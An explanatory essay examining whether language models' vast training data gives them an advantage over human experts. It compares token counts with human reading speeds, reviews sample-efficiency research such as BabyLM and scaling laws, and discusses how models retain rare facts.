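# Does reading far more than any human give AI an advantage over human experts?

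## What does the claim say, and how much more does an AI system read?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers train it for months on web pages, books, scientific papers and program code. No person could read a thousandth of this text in a lifetime. Many people conclude from this that AI systems must become experts faster than humans do.

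That conclusion confuses the volume of text read with the ability to connect sources and with practical competence. Someone who had read everything might notice links between sources and fields that a specialist misses, which would be a real advantage, but noticing them takes more than reading a lot. Practical competence means getting cases right, as a surgeon or a tax lawyer must, and how much of that ability comes from reading is an open question.

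### The argument, step by step

Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems read far more text than people do, and they read it faster.
2. A reader who reads more knows more.
3. Knowledge taken from text is enough to make an expert.
4. Therefore AI systems gain expertise faster than people.

Different evidence would count against each premise. The claim about volume would be weaker if most of the text counted in the published figures turned out to be repeats or machine-written filler.

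Reading more would be weaker evidence of knowing more if extra text stopped helping, or if models that had read the same amount differed widely in what they could do. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) gives some evidence of the second. It describes training a model called 801-30B from scratch after two shorter pilot runs. Training text is measured in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. After 1 trillion tokens, the first pilot averaged 47.78 on a set of 22 standard tests, the second 51.96 and the main run 56.83. The second pilot reached 56.48 after 3 trillion tokens, so the main run did slightly better on a third of the text. The team changed the data and the training recipe together, so the scores can't separate their effects, but the amount of text alone clearly did not determine how well each model did.

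The step from knowledge to expertise would fail if people or models that knew a literature very well did the corresponding work badly. That could happen wherever practitioners rely on tacit knowledge, which they use but have not put into words.

### Three ways a model reads

"Reading" covers three different processes in a language model, and they leave different things behind.

The largest is pretraining. A model begins as a huge set of numbers, called weights, that contain no knowledge. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly released models, documents the process in unusual detail.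 The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual writing. After pretraining, a model no longer has the documents, only what the adjustments left in its weights.

Developers can also continue training a model on documents they have chosen. The K2 Team did this with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material, weighted towards long documents, reasoning and code. The additional training can use as much material as the original. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training an existing model, Kimi K2, on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. A hospital or a law firm could do the same with its own files on a far smaller scale. This training also changes the model's weights, so the new material can inform its answers to every later question.

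The model then goes through post-training, which is further training on worked examples, human ratings and practice tasks. This shapes how the model uses what it has learned, and is closer to practice than to reading. The K2 Team trained separate versions of their largest model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each version attempted tasks, a checking program scored the results, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the versions into one model.

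The third way of reading happens while the model is in use. Its context window holds the text it can use as it answers. Reading this text doesn't change the model's weights, and the model retains none of it after the session ends. These windows have become large. DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, has one of a million tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. That is about 750,000 words, or more than fifty hours of human reading.

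For collections too big for the window, developers add retrieval, in which a search program picks out passages and gives them to the model. The model never receives what the search missed, and Morrissey (2026) points out in *ReadingMachine* that the system cannot detect what it left out. In his alternative, a model goes through the entire collection in pieces of about 3,500 characters and lists the claims in each that bear on a set of research questions. On 152 documents about industrial policy, this produced more than 17,500 separate claims. Morrissey presents the result as a demonstration and has not yet formally compared the method with others, but it shows that "the model has read these documents" can mean anything from processing a few retrieved passages to going through every page.

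The distinction also matters for keeping up to date. Meta released Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, but its training data stop at August 2024. The model could learn of a paper published that autumn only through its context window or more training, whereas a doctor could have read the paper the day it came out.

### Working out the volume

Comparing a person's reading with a model's pretraining requires an estimate of how fast people read. The best one comes from Brysbaert (2019), whose *How many words do we read per minute?* combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It found that adults reading English non-fiction silently average 238 words a minute. Many textbooks give 300, a figure that Brysbaert says is trusted partly because of a widely reproduced table of ten skilled readers, who appear to have been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

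For the size of the training set, 15 trillion tokens is a reasonable round number. The flagship of K2-Horizon is close to it, and so is Meta's Llama 3, at 15.6 trillion according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The usual conversion, which Our World in Data also gives, is 75 words to 100 tokens. Then:

$$15 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens} \times 0.75 \approx 11 \times 10^{12} \text{ words}$$

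$$\frac{11 \times 10^{12} \text{ words}}{238 \text{ words per minute}} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{10} \text{ minutes} \approx 90{,}000 \text{ years}$$

That is without sleep. At eight hours a day, every day of the year, it comes to about 270,000 years.

Some recent training sets are more than twice as large. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives a reported 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen3 models, and ForkLog, a news site, puts DeepSeek-V4 at over 32 trillion. Meta's model card, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, gives about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. That model has the highest count in a table of openly released models that Tramel (2026) compiled from developers' reports in *synthetic pretraining tracker*.

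| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Words (trillions) | Years, non-stop | Years, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 801-30B | 11.8 | 8.9 | 71,000 | 212,000 |
| Round figure | 15 | 11 | 90,000 | 270,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | over 32 | over 24 | over 190,000 | over 575,000 |
| Qwen3 | 36 | 27 | 216,000 | 647,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | about 40 | at most 30 | at most 240,000 | at most 719,000 |

The entry for Scout is an upper limit because its training data were not all text. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* describes the data as multimodal, and the conversion of three quarters of a word per token does not apply to image tokens. Other models may have trained on more than 40 trillion tokens, but several leading companies do not disclose their counts. Outsiders know little about the true figures. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, gives a range from tens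 to hundreds of trillions of tokens for frontier models.

Using a different reading speed changes the estimate of 90,000 years by less than a factor of two. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of about 71,000 to 122,000 years. People read more slowly when they have to remember the text. Brysbaert reports an older estimate by the reading researcher Ronald Carver of 200 words a minute when studying for a multiple-choice test and 138 when memorising. At the memorising rate, the reading would take 155,000 years.

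The text itself is a bigger source of doubt. Only about half of the training data for Llama 3 was general knowledge. Another quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was program code and 8% was multilingual, so "words" is a loose term for much of it. Some of the text is also repeated. The 801-30B team had 10.5 trillion unique tokens for a run of 11.8 trillion, so at least a tenth of the run was repetition. A growing share of training text is synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. The K2 Team produced about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text this way, including reworded versions of existing material, which add to the token count without adding new facts.

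These corrections are worth making, but the first premise is still true as far as volume goes. If two thirds of a 15-trillion-token training set were synthetic and all of that were thrown away, the remaining 5 trillion tokens would still take a person 30,000 years to read without a break, and longer in practice. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives 400 million words as a rough upper bound on all the language a literate 20-year-old has met. The 11 trillion words are about 28,000 times as much.

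### Why faster reading does not help

The eyes partly limit how far speed reading could narrow the gap. They move across a page in jumps and take in text only during the pauses between them. Brysbaert repeats a rough calculation by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg, in which a reader who sees about seven letters clearly per pause and pauses four times a second takes in 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words once spaces are counted. That is close to the speeds researchers measure. Brysbaert himself thinks language processing may set the limit, since reading rates are in line with the fastest speech that listeners can follow.

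Rayner, Schotter, Masson and colleagues (2016), in *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, reviewed the research on speed reading and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. They think it unlikely that anyone can go from about 250 words a minute to 500 or 750 and understand the text as well as before. Skimming works if moderate comprehension is enough. Education Progress puts the top speed recorded in the laboratory at no more than 800 words a minute, at an optimised print size. Sustaining that speed would cut the 90,000 years to about 27,000.

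A specialist needs to read far less than everything, so a more practical comparison is with the literature of one field. A scientist or doctor who read professional literature for two hours on each of 250 working days, at Carver's studying speed of 200 words a minute, would read 6 million words a year, or a thousand papers of 6,000 words each. Few people with patients or a laboratory to look after could read that much. In a field that publishes 10,000 such papers a year, this reader would cover a tenth. The same 6 million words are about 8 million tokens, which would fit inside the 10-million-token context window that Meta lists for Llama 4 Scout, though a model does not necessarily make good use of all the text in its window.

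Morrissey argues that in research, policy and law, more is now written than even coordinated teams can read, and that important findings go unnoticed as a result. He gives no counts, and the size of the problem surely varies by field. Experts also choose what they read, and one who picks the right hundred papers out of 10,000 may lose little by skipping the rest. But nobody can be certain which hundred are right without reading the others, and Morrissey adds that reviewers' views shift as they read, which affects what they select next. Wide coverage is therefore useful, but much less so than the ratio of words read suggests.

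### Three meanings of "faster"

The conclusion of the argument is about speed, and here it helps to ask: faster per what?

An AI system in training reads far more per hour than a person does. SII and Xinxu AI trained 801-30B on 11.8 trillion tokens within three months, or about 4 billion words an hour. A person reads around 14,000 words an hour, so the training run was nearly 290,000 times as fast. The true rate was higher, because the three months also included the two pilot runs. SII and Xinxu AI report that such a run takes hundreds of thousands of processor-hours. If we assume half a million, each processor processed some 18 million words an hour, about 1,200 times the human rate, and the rest of the advantage came from running a few hundred of them at once.

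A learner that gains more from each word it reads is more sample efficient, meaning that it needs less data to reach a given level of performance. A system can learn far more than a human per hour and still learn far less per word, as Dwarkesh argues current models do.

The remaining sense is per unit of work served. Training a person produces one expert, who can work on one thing at a time, and the next student has to start from the beginning. Training a model produces a file of weights, 758 gigabytes for the largest K2-Horizon model, and anyone with suitable computers can run as many copies as they like. Dwarkesh argues that training can therefore be extremely wasteful and still be worthwhile, since its cost is spread over billions of sessions. Over just one billion sessions, the 11 trillion words, or 90,000 years of reading, come to about 11,000 words per session, which a person would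 read in about 47 minutes.

A drawback of copying is that ten thousand copies of one model have the same gaps, because they were trained on the same text. In a group of ten thousand doctors, who have read different journals and treated different patients, one may know what another missed.

The sense that matters depends on who is asking. A company that wants millions of routine contracts checked should care about the cost per contract, and running many copies gives AI an enormous advantage there. For a researcher in a new field with only fifty papers, reading speed hardly matters, because anyone can read them all. The advantage goes to whoever learns most from each paper.

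### What counts as expertise

The argument also depends on what "expert" means. Expertise is best defined as reliably superior performance on the tasks of a field, including cases the expert has not met before. An occasional brilliant answer is not enough, and neither is memorising old cases. If expertise instead meant knowing the literature, the third premise would be true by definition, but it would be little help in judging who can do the work, such as surgery.

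The second condition is a particular problem for language models, because a model trained on much of the internet may have been trained on the exam questions. Frank raises this problem for comparisons between models and children, and asks for clear evidence that a model is passing a test rather than recalling it. The problem also applies to medical or legal exams whose questions circulate online.

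Fluent talk about a subject is weak evidence that a language model can do an expert's work. Among people it is a fairly good sign, since most of those who can discuss heart surgery in detail learned the vocabulary while training to do it or working alongside people who do. A language model learns the vocabulary in pretraining by predicting text, much of which experts wrote. This selects almost directly for sounding like an expert, so we should expect a model to sound like one whether or not it can do the work. Better evidence comes from results that someone can check independently of how well the answer reads, such as a diagnosis that later tests confirm or a program that runs.

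Measured this way, a model can be strong in one field and weak in another. The K2 Team compared their flagship model with four other open models released around the same time. It came first or second on most tests of programming and multi-step computer tasks. Its main weakness was expert-level scientific reasoning, even though its 15 trillion tokens of training text included scientific literature.

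## Who learns more from each page?

People learn far more than language models do from the same amount of text. It is harder to say how much more, because the best-known figures compare how much people and models have read, whereas sample efficiency depends on how much each needed to read to reach the same level.

Frank estimates that models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language input as children. He starts from a generous estimate of a million words a month spoken around a child, which comes to 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by age twenty. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million a year. Some children hear only a tenth as much speech, perhaps 6 million words by age five, but can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

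The largest training set Frank mentioned in 2023 had 3.6 trillion tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, has read about 190,000 times as many words as Frank estimates for a five-year-old exposed to plenty of language, and nearly two million times as many as for one exposed to little.

Dwarkesh compares models with young adults instead and calls the difference "close to a million fold". He estimates that a person takes in 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. That is reasonable, since sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years would give 210 million words. But his range for frontier models, tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, doesn't quite support his conclusion. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion. A ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens, five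 times as many as Llama 4 Scout was trained on. For training sets of 15 to 40 trillion tokens, the ratio is 75,000 to 200,000.

Even the corrected ratio is a poor measure of sample efficiency, because the model and the person learn different things. A model can answer questions about organic chemistry, Portuguese grammar and contract law, and few eighteen-year-olds can do all three. Some of the 15 trillion tokens went toward this breadth. A better test would be to train a model on about as much language as a person gets and then compare what each can do.

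### Models on a child's word budget

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition for researchers, does this. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), written by the organisers, describes the 2025 round. Entrants in the main "Strict" track train a model on at most 100 million words, and those in "Strict-Small" on at most 10 million. They may choose their own text or use a standard collection. For the Strict track, this collection contains 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and some adult conversation.

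Entrants may go through the text more than once, but since 2025 the total has been limited to 1 billion words, counting repeats, or about ten passes through 100 million words. The organisers added the limit because children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times, and because teams with more computing power had been gaining an advantage by repeating the data.

Several of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. BLiMP, a grammar test, pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model scores a point if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Other tests cover basic world knowledge, reading comprehension and keeping track of objects moved between boxes. The organisers also scored how closely models resemble people, for instance whether human readers spend longer on words to which a model assigns a low probability.

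Fifteen participants submitted 32 models. For most tracks, the organisers used strong methods from earlier rounds as baselines. The best new models did not always beat them:

| Track | Language tasks: best new model | Language tasks: best baseline | Human-likeness: best new model | Human-likeness: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (100 million words) | 58.4 | 63.0 | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small (10 million words) | 58.3 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 19.8 |
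| Interaction | 54.4 | 54.1 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| Multimodal | 49.0 | 55.8 | −9.3 | 7.6 |

In the main track, nobody improved on GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. Most of the methods that worked best in 2025 also changed the training exercise or the model's internal design. The most popular idea, giving the model its text in a planned order, like a school curriculum, was less effective. Using more computing power did not reliably help either, except in the Interaction track.

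How the entries compare with people depends heavily on the test. On BLiMP, some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so 100 million words seem to be enough to learn much of English grammar. On GLUE, a set of comprehension and inference tasks, the entries fell short of both that model and people.

Models at this scale also don't reliably learn from examples placed in their context window. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to replace some of the extra training in their tests with prompts, but had to give up the idea. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even 2.5 billion is nearly five times Frank's upper bound for a literate 20-year-old.

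Two of Frank's candidate explanations for the human advantage are that children connect words with what they see and touch, and that they learn in conversation. *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, similarly stresses that children explore and create their own opportunities to learn. BabyLM has tried crude versions of Frank's two ideas. In its Multimodal track, half of the words came with images, and in its Interaction track, a larger model corrected or scored what the small model wrote. Neither helped much. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no Interaction entry outperformed the models in the Strict track and no Multimodal entry beat the baselines, so the organisers merged both tracks into the main ones for 2026.

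This is weak evidence against the explanations, because the Multimodal track received a single entry in 2025 and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for being in a kitchen with a parent. It does show that adding pictures or a teacher isn't an easy fix. The results of the 2026 round are due at a workshop in Budapest at the end of October.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) make a more specific comparison in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. They tested grammatical rules that children master despite rarely hearing sentences that would settle what the rule is. One is pronoun binding. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" has to refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong even though the sentence also mentions a boy.

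The team trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words of mostly child-appropriate text and tested them on 1,000 such pairs. Guessing would score 50%. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, scored about 53% after 10 million words, 57% after 30 million, 62 to 65% after 50 million and 73% after 100 million. Scores were still rising at 100 million words, but Yang and colleagues describe a plateau at around 75%, and GPT-2, an older transformer trained on 40 gigabytes of text, reached only 77.5%. In earlier studies, children were 57.5% accurate at age four and 89.4% at six. By Frank's generous estimate, a six-year-old has heard about 72 million words.

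The children acted out sentences or answered questions, while the models compared probabilities, so Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly. Still, the children clearly improved faster. The researchers also built helpful biases into the models, such as a preference for nearby words that fades during training. These improved grammar in general but did not consistently help with the rules in question. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% in every category, which shows that a large enough model with enough text can learn them.

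Expertise depends more on knowledge than on grammar, and models seem to learn less knowledge than grammar from small amounts of text. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts from cameras that young children in 20 families wore at home. One model, trained on the speech from all the families (2.8 million tokens), chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time but scored only 50.1% on a test of everyday world knowledge, where guessing gives 50%. The children had heard much more speech than the cameras recorded and had also seen what people were talking about, so this isn't a fair comparison between model and child. But the results suggest that how much a model learns from a small amount of text depends on what it has to learn.

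### Would a much larger model need less text?

Larger models learn more from each token than smaller ones. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections between its cells, while Dwarkesh guesses that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Models may therefore learn less than people from each page only because they are smaller than brains.

Dwarkesh answers with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error in predicting text to its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, in their paper on a model called Chinchilla:

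$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here *L* is the prediction error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second and third terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data, respectively. Researchers find the constants *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* by training many models and fitting the curve.

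The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. On a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger therefore has to make do with about 1% less text. The extra size lowers the size term by *a* per cent of its value, and the missing text raises the data term by *b* per cent of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

$$a \cdot \frac{A}{N^{a}} = b \cdot \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

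So at that point the size term is *b*/*a* times the data term. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1 + *b*/*a* times its old value before the total error is back where it started. Since the data term shrinks with the power *b* of the number of tokens, the model can reach the same error with less text by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

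With Hoffmann's values, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, this is about 8.5, which Dwarkesh rounds to ten. An infinitely large model would need about an eighth of the text, but closing the gap with humans would require cutting the text by a factor of tens of thousands. Making the model twenty times larger, to match the brain by Dwarkesh's figures, would cut it by a factor of only about 4.5.

Dwarkesh says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of this result, and the algebra supports this. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original fit, estimated *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37, which lowers the saving to about 7.1. The saving grows as *b* gets smaller, but it never exceeds $e^{1/a}$, which is about 19 for *a* = 0.34. For a saving of 50,000, *a* would have to be under 0.1, far below any of these estimates.

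His choice of starting point matters more. He starts with a model that has the best balance of size and text for its training budget, about 20 tokens per parameter in the Chinchilla recipe. Developers often train smaller models on much more text, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. A model trained on a hundred times the balanced amount of text has a very small data term, and most of its remaining error comes from its size. By the same formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 140 times less text. That is a much bigger saving than Dwarkesh's factor of ten, but it still leaves a factor of several hundred to explain.

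The formula also rests on the assumption that size and data act independently, because it simply adds the two terms. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found it wrong. The formula's errors were largest, reaching several per cent, for models that were very large or very small for their amount of text, and an infinitely large model is the extreme case. They propose raising the sum of the two terms to a further power:

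$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{k}$$

This reduced the errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their comparisons. But it doesn't support the idea that size can replace text, because the extra power applies to the whole sum. When the total error stays fixed, the power drops out and the expression for the saving is unchanged, so only the fitted values of *a* and *b* can change the answer. Videau and colleagues also found that increasing size and data together lowers the error by more than the separate effects would suggest, so a huge model probably needs plenty of text to make use of its size.

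Researchers fit these curves to models of one general design, trained in one general way, usually without repeating any text. We therefore can't use the formulas to predict whether a different way of learning would do better. Dwarkesh concludes that humans are on a different curve. If so, a better learning method might close the gap even though a larger model of the present kind can't.

### Is the comparison fair?

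One objection is that evolution trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years before birth, so a newborn is not an untrained network. Dwarkesh replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, or one byte for each of its 3 billion letters, though 750 megabytes would be enough because there are only four possible letters. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up about a thousand times as much space. He thinks evolution instead found good settings for learning, including what the brain should try to get right, and that the knowledge comes from experience.

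This reply refutes the idea that babies inherit something like a finished language model. It is weaker against Frank's version, in which infants start with a basic grasp of objects, agents and events, or with brain structures that quickly lead to one. A few useful starting assumptions may take up little space and greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Such assumptions would explain why people learn so much from each page, but they wouldn't change the fact that people do.

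Others say the count leaves out most of what a child takes in. The essay *On the efficiency of human intelligence* compares a three-year-old with Llama 65B, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 22.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per token. The child has been awake for about 47 million seconds, and so has received more raw data than the model if the senses took in more than 474,000 bits a second on average. The essay's estimate for vision alone is 26 billion bits a second, but it treats the eye as a perfect camera. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain only about 10 million bits a second, which is still some twenty times the threshold. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold rises to about 5 million bits a second, still below the retina's rate.

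Dwarkesh grants that sensory experience might bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would then have had a few dozen to 1,500 times as much data as a person, rather than 75,000 times as much. But he points out that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, and they do not become less capable adults. Deafblind people are an even stronger case, since they lack both of the main senses for learning about distant things. Vision makes up most of the raw data in these estimates, so if people can do without it, the number of bits can't explain their efficiency. This doesn't mean a mind could develop from text alone, because deafblind people still move, touch things and deal with other people.

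The most important objection, where expertise is concerned, is that people start with prior experience. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but only after sixteen years of learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Comparing those 20 hours with the whole training of a self-driving system leaves out what the teenager had already learned, while counting everything the network learned from scratch. A law student likewise brings a lifetime of language and common sense to the first textbook.

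There is good evidence that prior experience accounts for much of the speed at which people learn. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple video game with ladders, keys and monsters, then disguised the objects so that players could no longer guess what they were for. With the main visual clues gone, people took more than twenty minutes to finish, up from under two. Players had been quick because they already knew that ladders are for climbing and that spikes are dangerous.

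Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees that the usual driving comparison is unequal. He would make it equal by giving a known, general-purpose learning program the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and games, and then thirty hours of driving practice. He argues that if this produced a driver as good as a person, somebody would have done it, because it would be far easier than what companies such as Waymo and Tesla have done. Dwarkesh adds that even if all sixteen years of a teenager's life count as training data, the teenager has needed a thousand to ten thousand times less data than those companies' cars.

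One could respond to Byrnes that a car's computer is too small to run a model with enough general knowledge, so the hardware may be to blame. He doesn't accept this, and the question remains open for driving. A fair comparison is easier for reading, because a pretrained language model also has a broad education before it starts on a specialty. Kim and colleagues trained a pretrained model further on mathematics. Their most data-efficient method used 4 billion tokens, or about 3 billion words, which would fill 30,000 long books. No mathematics student reads a hundredth of that. Dwarkesh makes the same point about programming, noting that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language.

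Once pretrained, models can learn in a quicker way, often picking up a new task from a few examples or a page of instructions in the context window. Frank says many observers find this ability the most interesting thing about them. A model learning this way may need no more examples than a person does. But this learning doesn't change the model's weights, so the comparison with people is closest for tasks that fit within a single session.

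### Getting more out of limited text

Until recently, developers had little reason to economise on text because they could always get more. But Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3% while the computing power spent on pretraining quadruples. They therefore asked how good a model can get if text is limited and computing power is not.

The obvious way to learn more from a text is to read it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same data were almost as good as fresh text, but that many more added little. In their formula, every extra pass reduces the error at least slightly, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the error eventually rises. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, which happens to be Dwarkesh's figure for how much language a person takes in by adulthood. After too many passes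 the models began to overfit, which means that they learned the details of their training text and got worse at predicting new text. Making the models larger also led to overfitting, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Two changes helped. One was much stronger weight decay, a technique that pulls the weights towards zero during training and so makes it harder for a model to memorise. For the largest models, the best setting was over thirty times the usual one. With it, the error fell steadily as models grew, but it was heading for a limit of 3.43 however large they became. The other was to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns because it starts from different random weights and sees the text in a different order. With enough models, the limit fell to 3.34, and to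 3.27 with better settings.

Kim and colleagues estimate that their combined method reaches the same error as standard training with 5.17 times less data. By that estimate, a model with a human lifetime's worth of language and practically unlimited computing power would do about as well as an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. In the mathematics experiment, training on the 4 billion tokens gave a better result than a standard single run on the full 73 billion. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold improvement, though some of it reflects how wasteful the standard run was.

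Running many models together would take a lot of computing, but it isn't always necessary. Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage. The extra computing can therefore happen mostly in training. These gains are large for the field, and the team expects them to persist with more text, although that is an extrapolation. Even cutting the text needed by a factor of 17.5 would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 3,000-fold.

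### When it matters

For common tasks in well-documented fields, the waste may hardly matter. There is already a huge amount of text from programming, tax returns and everyday contract work, developers can pay specialists to write more, and one training run serves many copies of the model. Dwarkesh expects training models on these tasks to produce a lot of economic value. He also thinks that many jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

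The situation is very different in a field with few documents. The whole literature on a rare disease might be fifty papers of 6,000 words each, or about 400,000 tokens. The smallest amount of data that Kim and colleagues used was 500 times as much, and models were already overfitting on it. Further training on the papers alone would be unlikely to make a model an expert on the disease. It would have to rely on what it had learned from neighbouring fields and on the papers in its context window, where all fifty would fit. A specialist could study them in about 25 hours and would still remember what she had learned when she saw her next patient.

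## How much of what it reads can a language model use?

A doctor who has studied a paper on a rare disease can usually answer questions about it, however a colleague phrases them. A language model may fail to answer them, even if it was trained on the paper and can recite it. The size of a training set, such as 15 trillion tokens, is therefore a poor measure of how much information a model can give in its answers.

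### How a fact gets into the weights

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of invented people. Suppose a model is trained on a sentence stating that one of these people, Anya Briar Forger, spent her early years in Princeton.

The training program cuts the sentence into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through the layers of the network, where the weights transform them and mix in information from earlier tokens. From the result, an untrained model might give "Princeton" a probability *p* of one in 50,000 of coming next. The program then works out the error:

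$$L = -\ln p$$

Here the error is about 10.8, and it would be zero if the model had been certain of the right word. For every weight *w*, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. Developers keep it small because the same weights hold everything else the model has learned. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) raised it thirtyfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0003, to help a model take in more facts. The larger steps damaged abilities the model already had, and the team had to mix in more general text to restore them.

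One mention therefore makes "Princeton" only slightly more likely. The adjustment strengthens the link between "Princeton" and whatever in the earlier text helps to predict it, rather than recording a fact about Anya. The helpful text could be her name, but it could also be her birth date or the phrase "early years in". Training on later documents changes the same weights and may undo some of this. If many documents mention Anya and Princeton in different contexts, the adjustments to the link between the two add up, because that link is what the documents have in common.

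Much of this storage seems to happen in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's numbers separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites research finding that these layers work like a lookup table, where a name brings up the facts attached to it. The paper puts a model's capacity at about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's data has 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes about 16 bits, the capacity of four to eight parameters. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Dwarkesh's guess for frontier models, could store 10 to 20 trillion bits. For a training set of 15 trillion tokens, that is about one bit per token, too little to keep the text word for word.

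### Rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) examined how models' accuracy varies with how often a fact appears in their training data. For each question, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For example, if the question was where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. These counts overstate how often the training data gave the answer, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

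People with the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped considerably on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the model probably did well on them the first time because it had read those documents.

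The team's strongest evidence against the argument from volume is that different collections of web text cover the same things. The team ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of four large collections, and the rankings were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Adding another collection of web pages would mostly repeat facts that are already common. The team expected little improvement from five times as much text, and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

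That estimate now looks too pessimistic. Frontier models are probably a small fraction of that size, yet they answer many obscure questions correctly. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), they also still give many false answers, which tests of well-known facts tend to miss. A better test would use questions such as which American television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*.

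AA-Omniscience tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and it counts wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model can lower it by admitting ignorance. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly.

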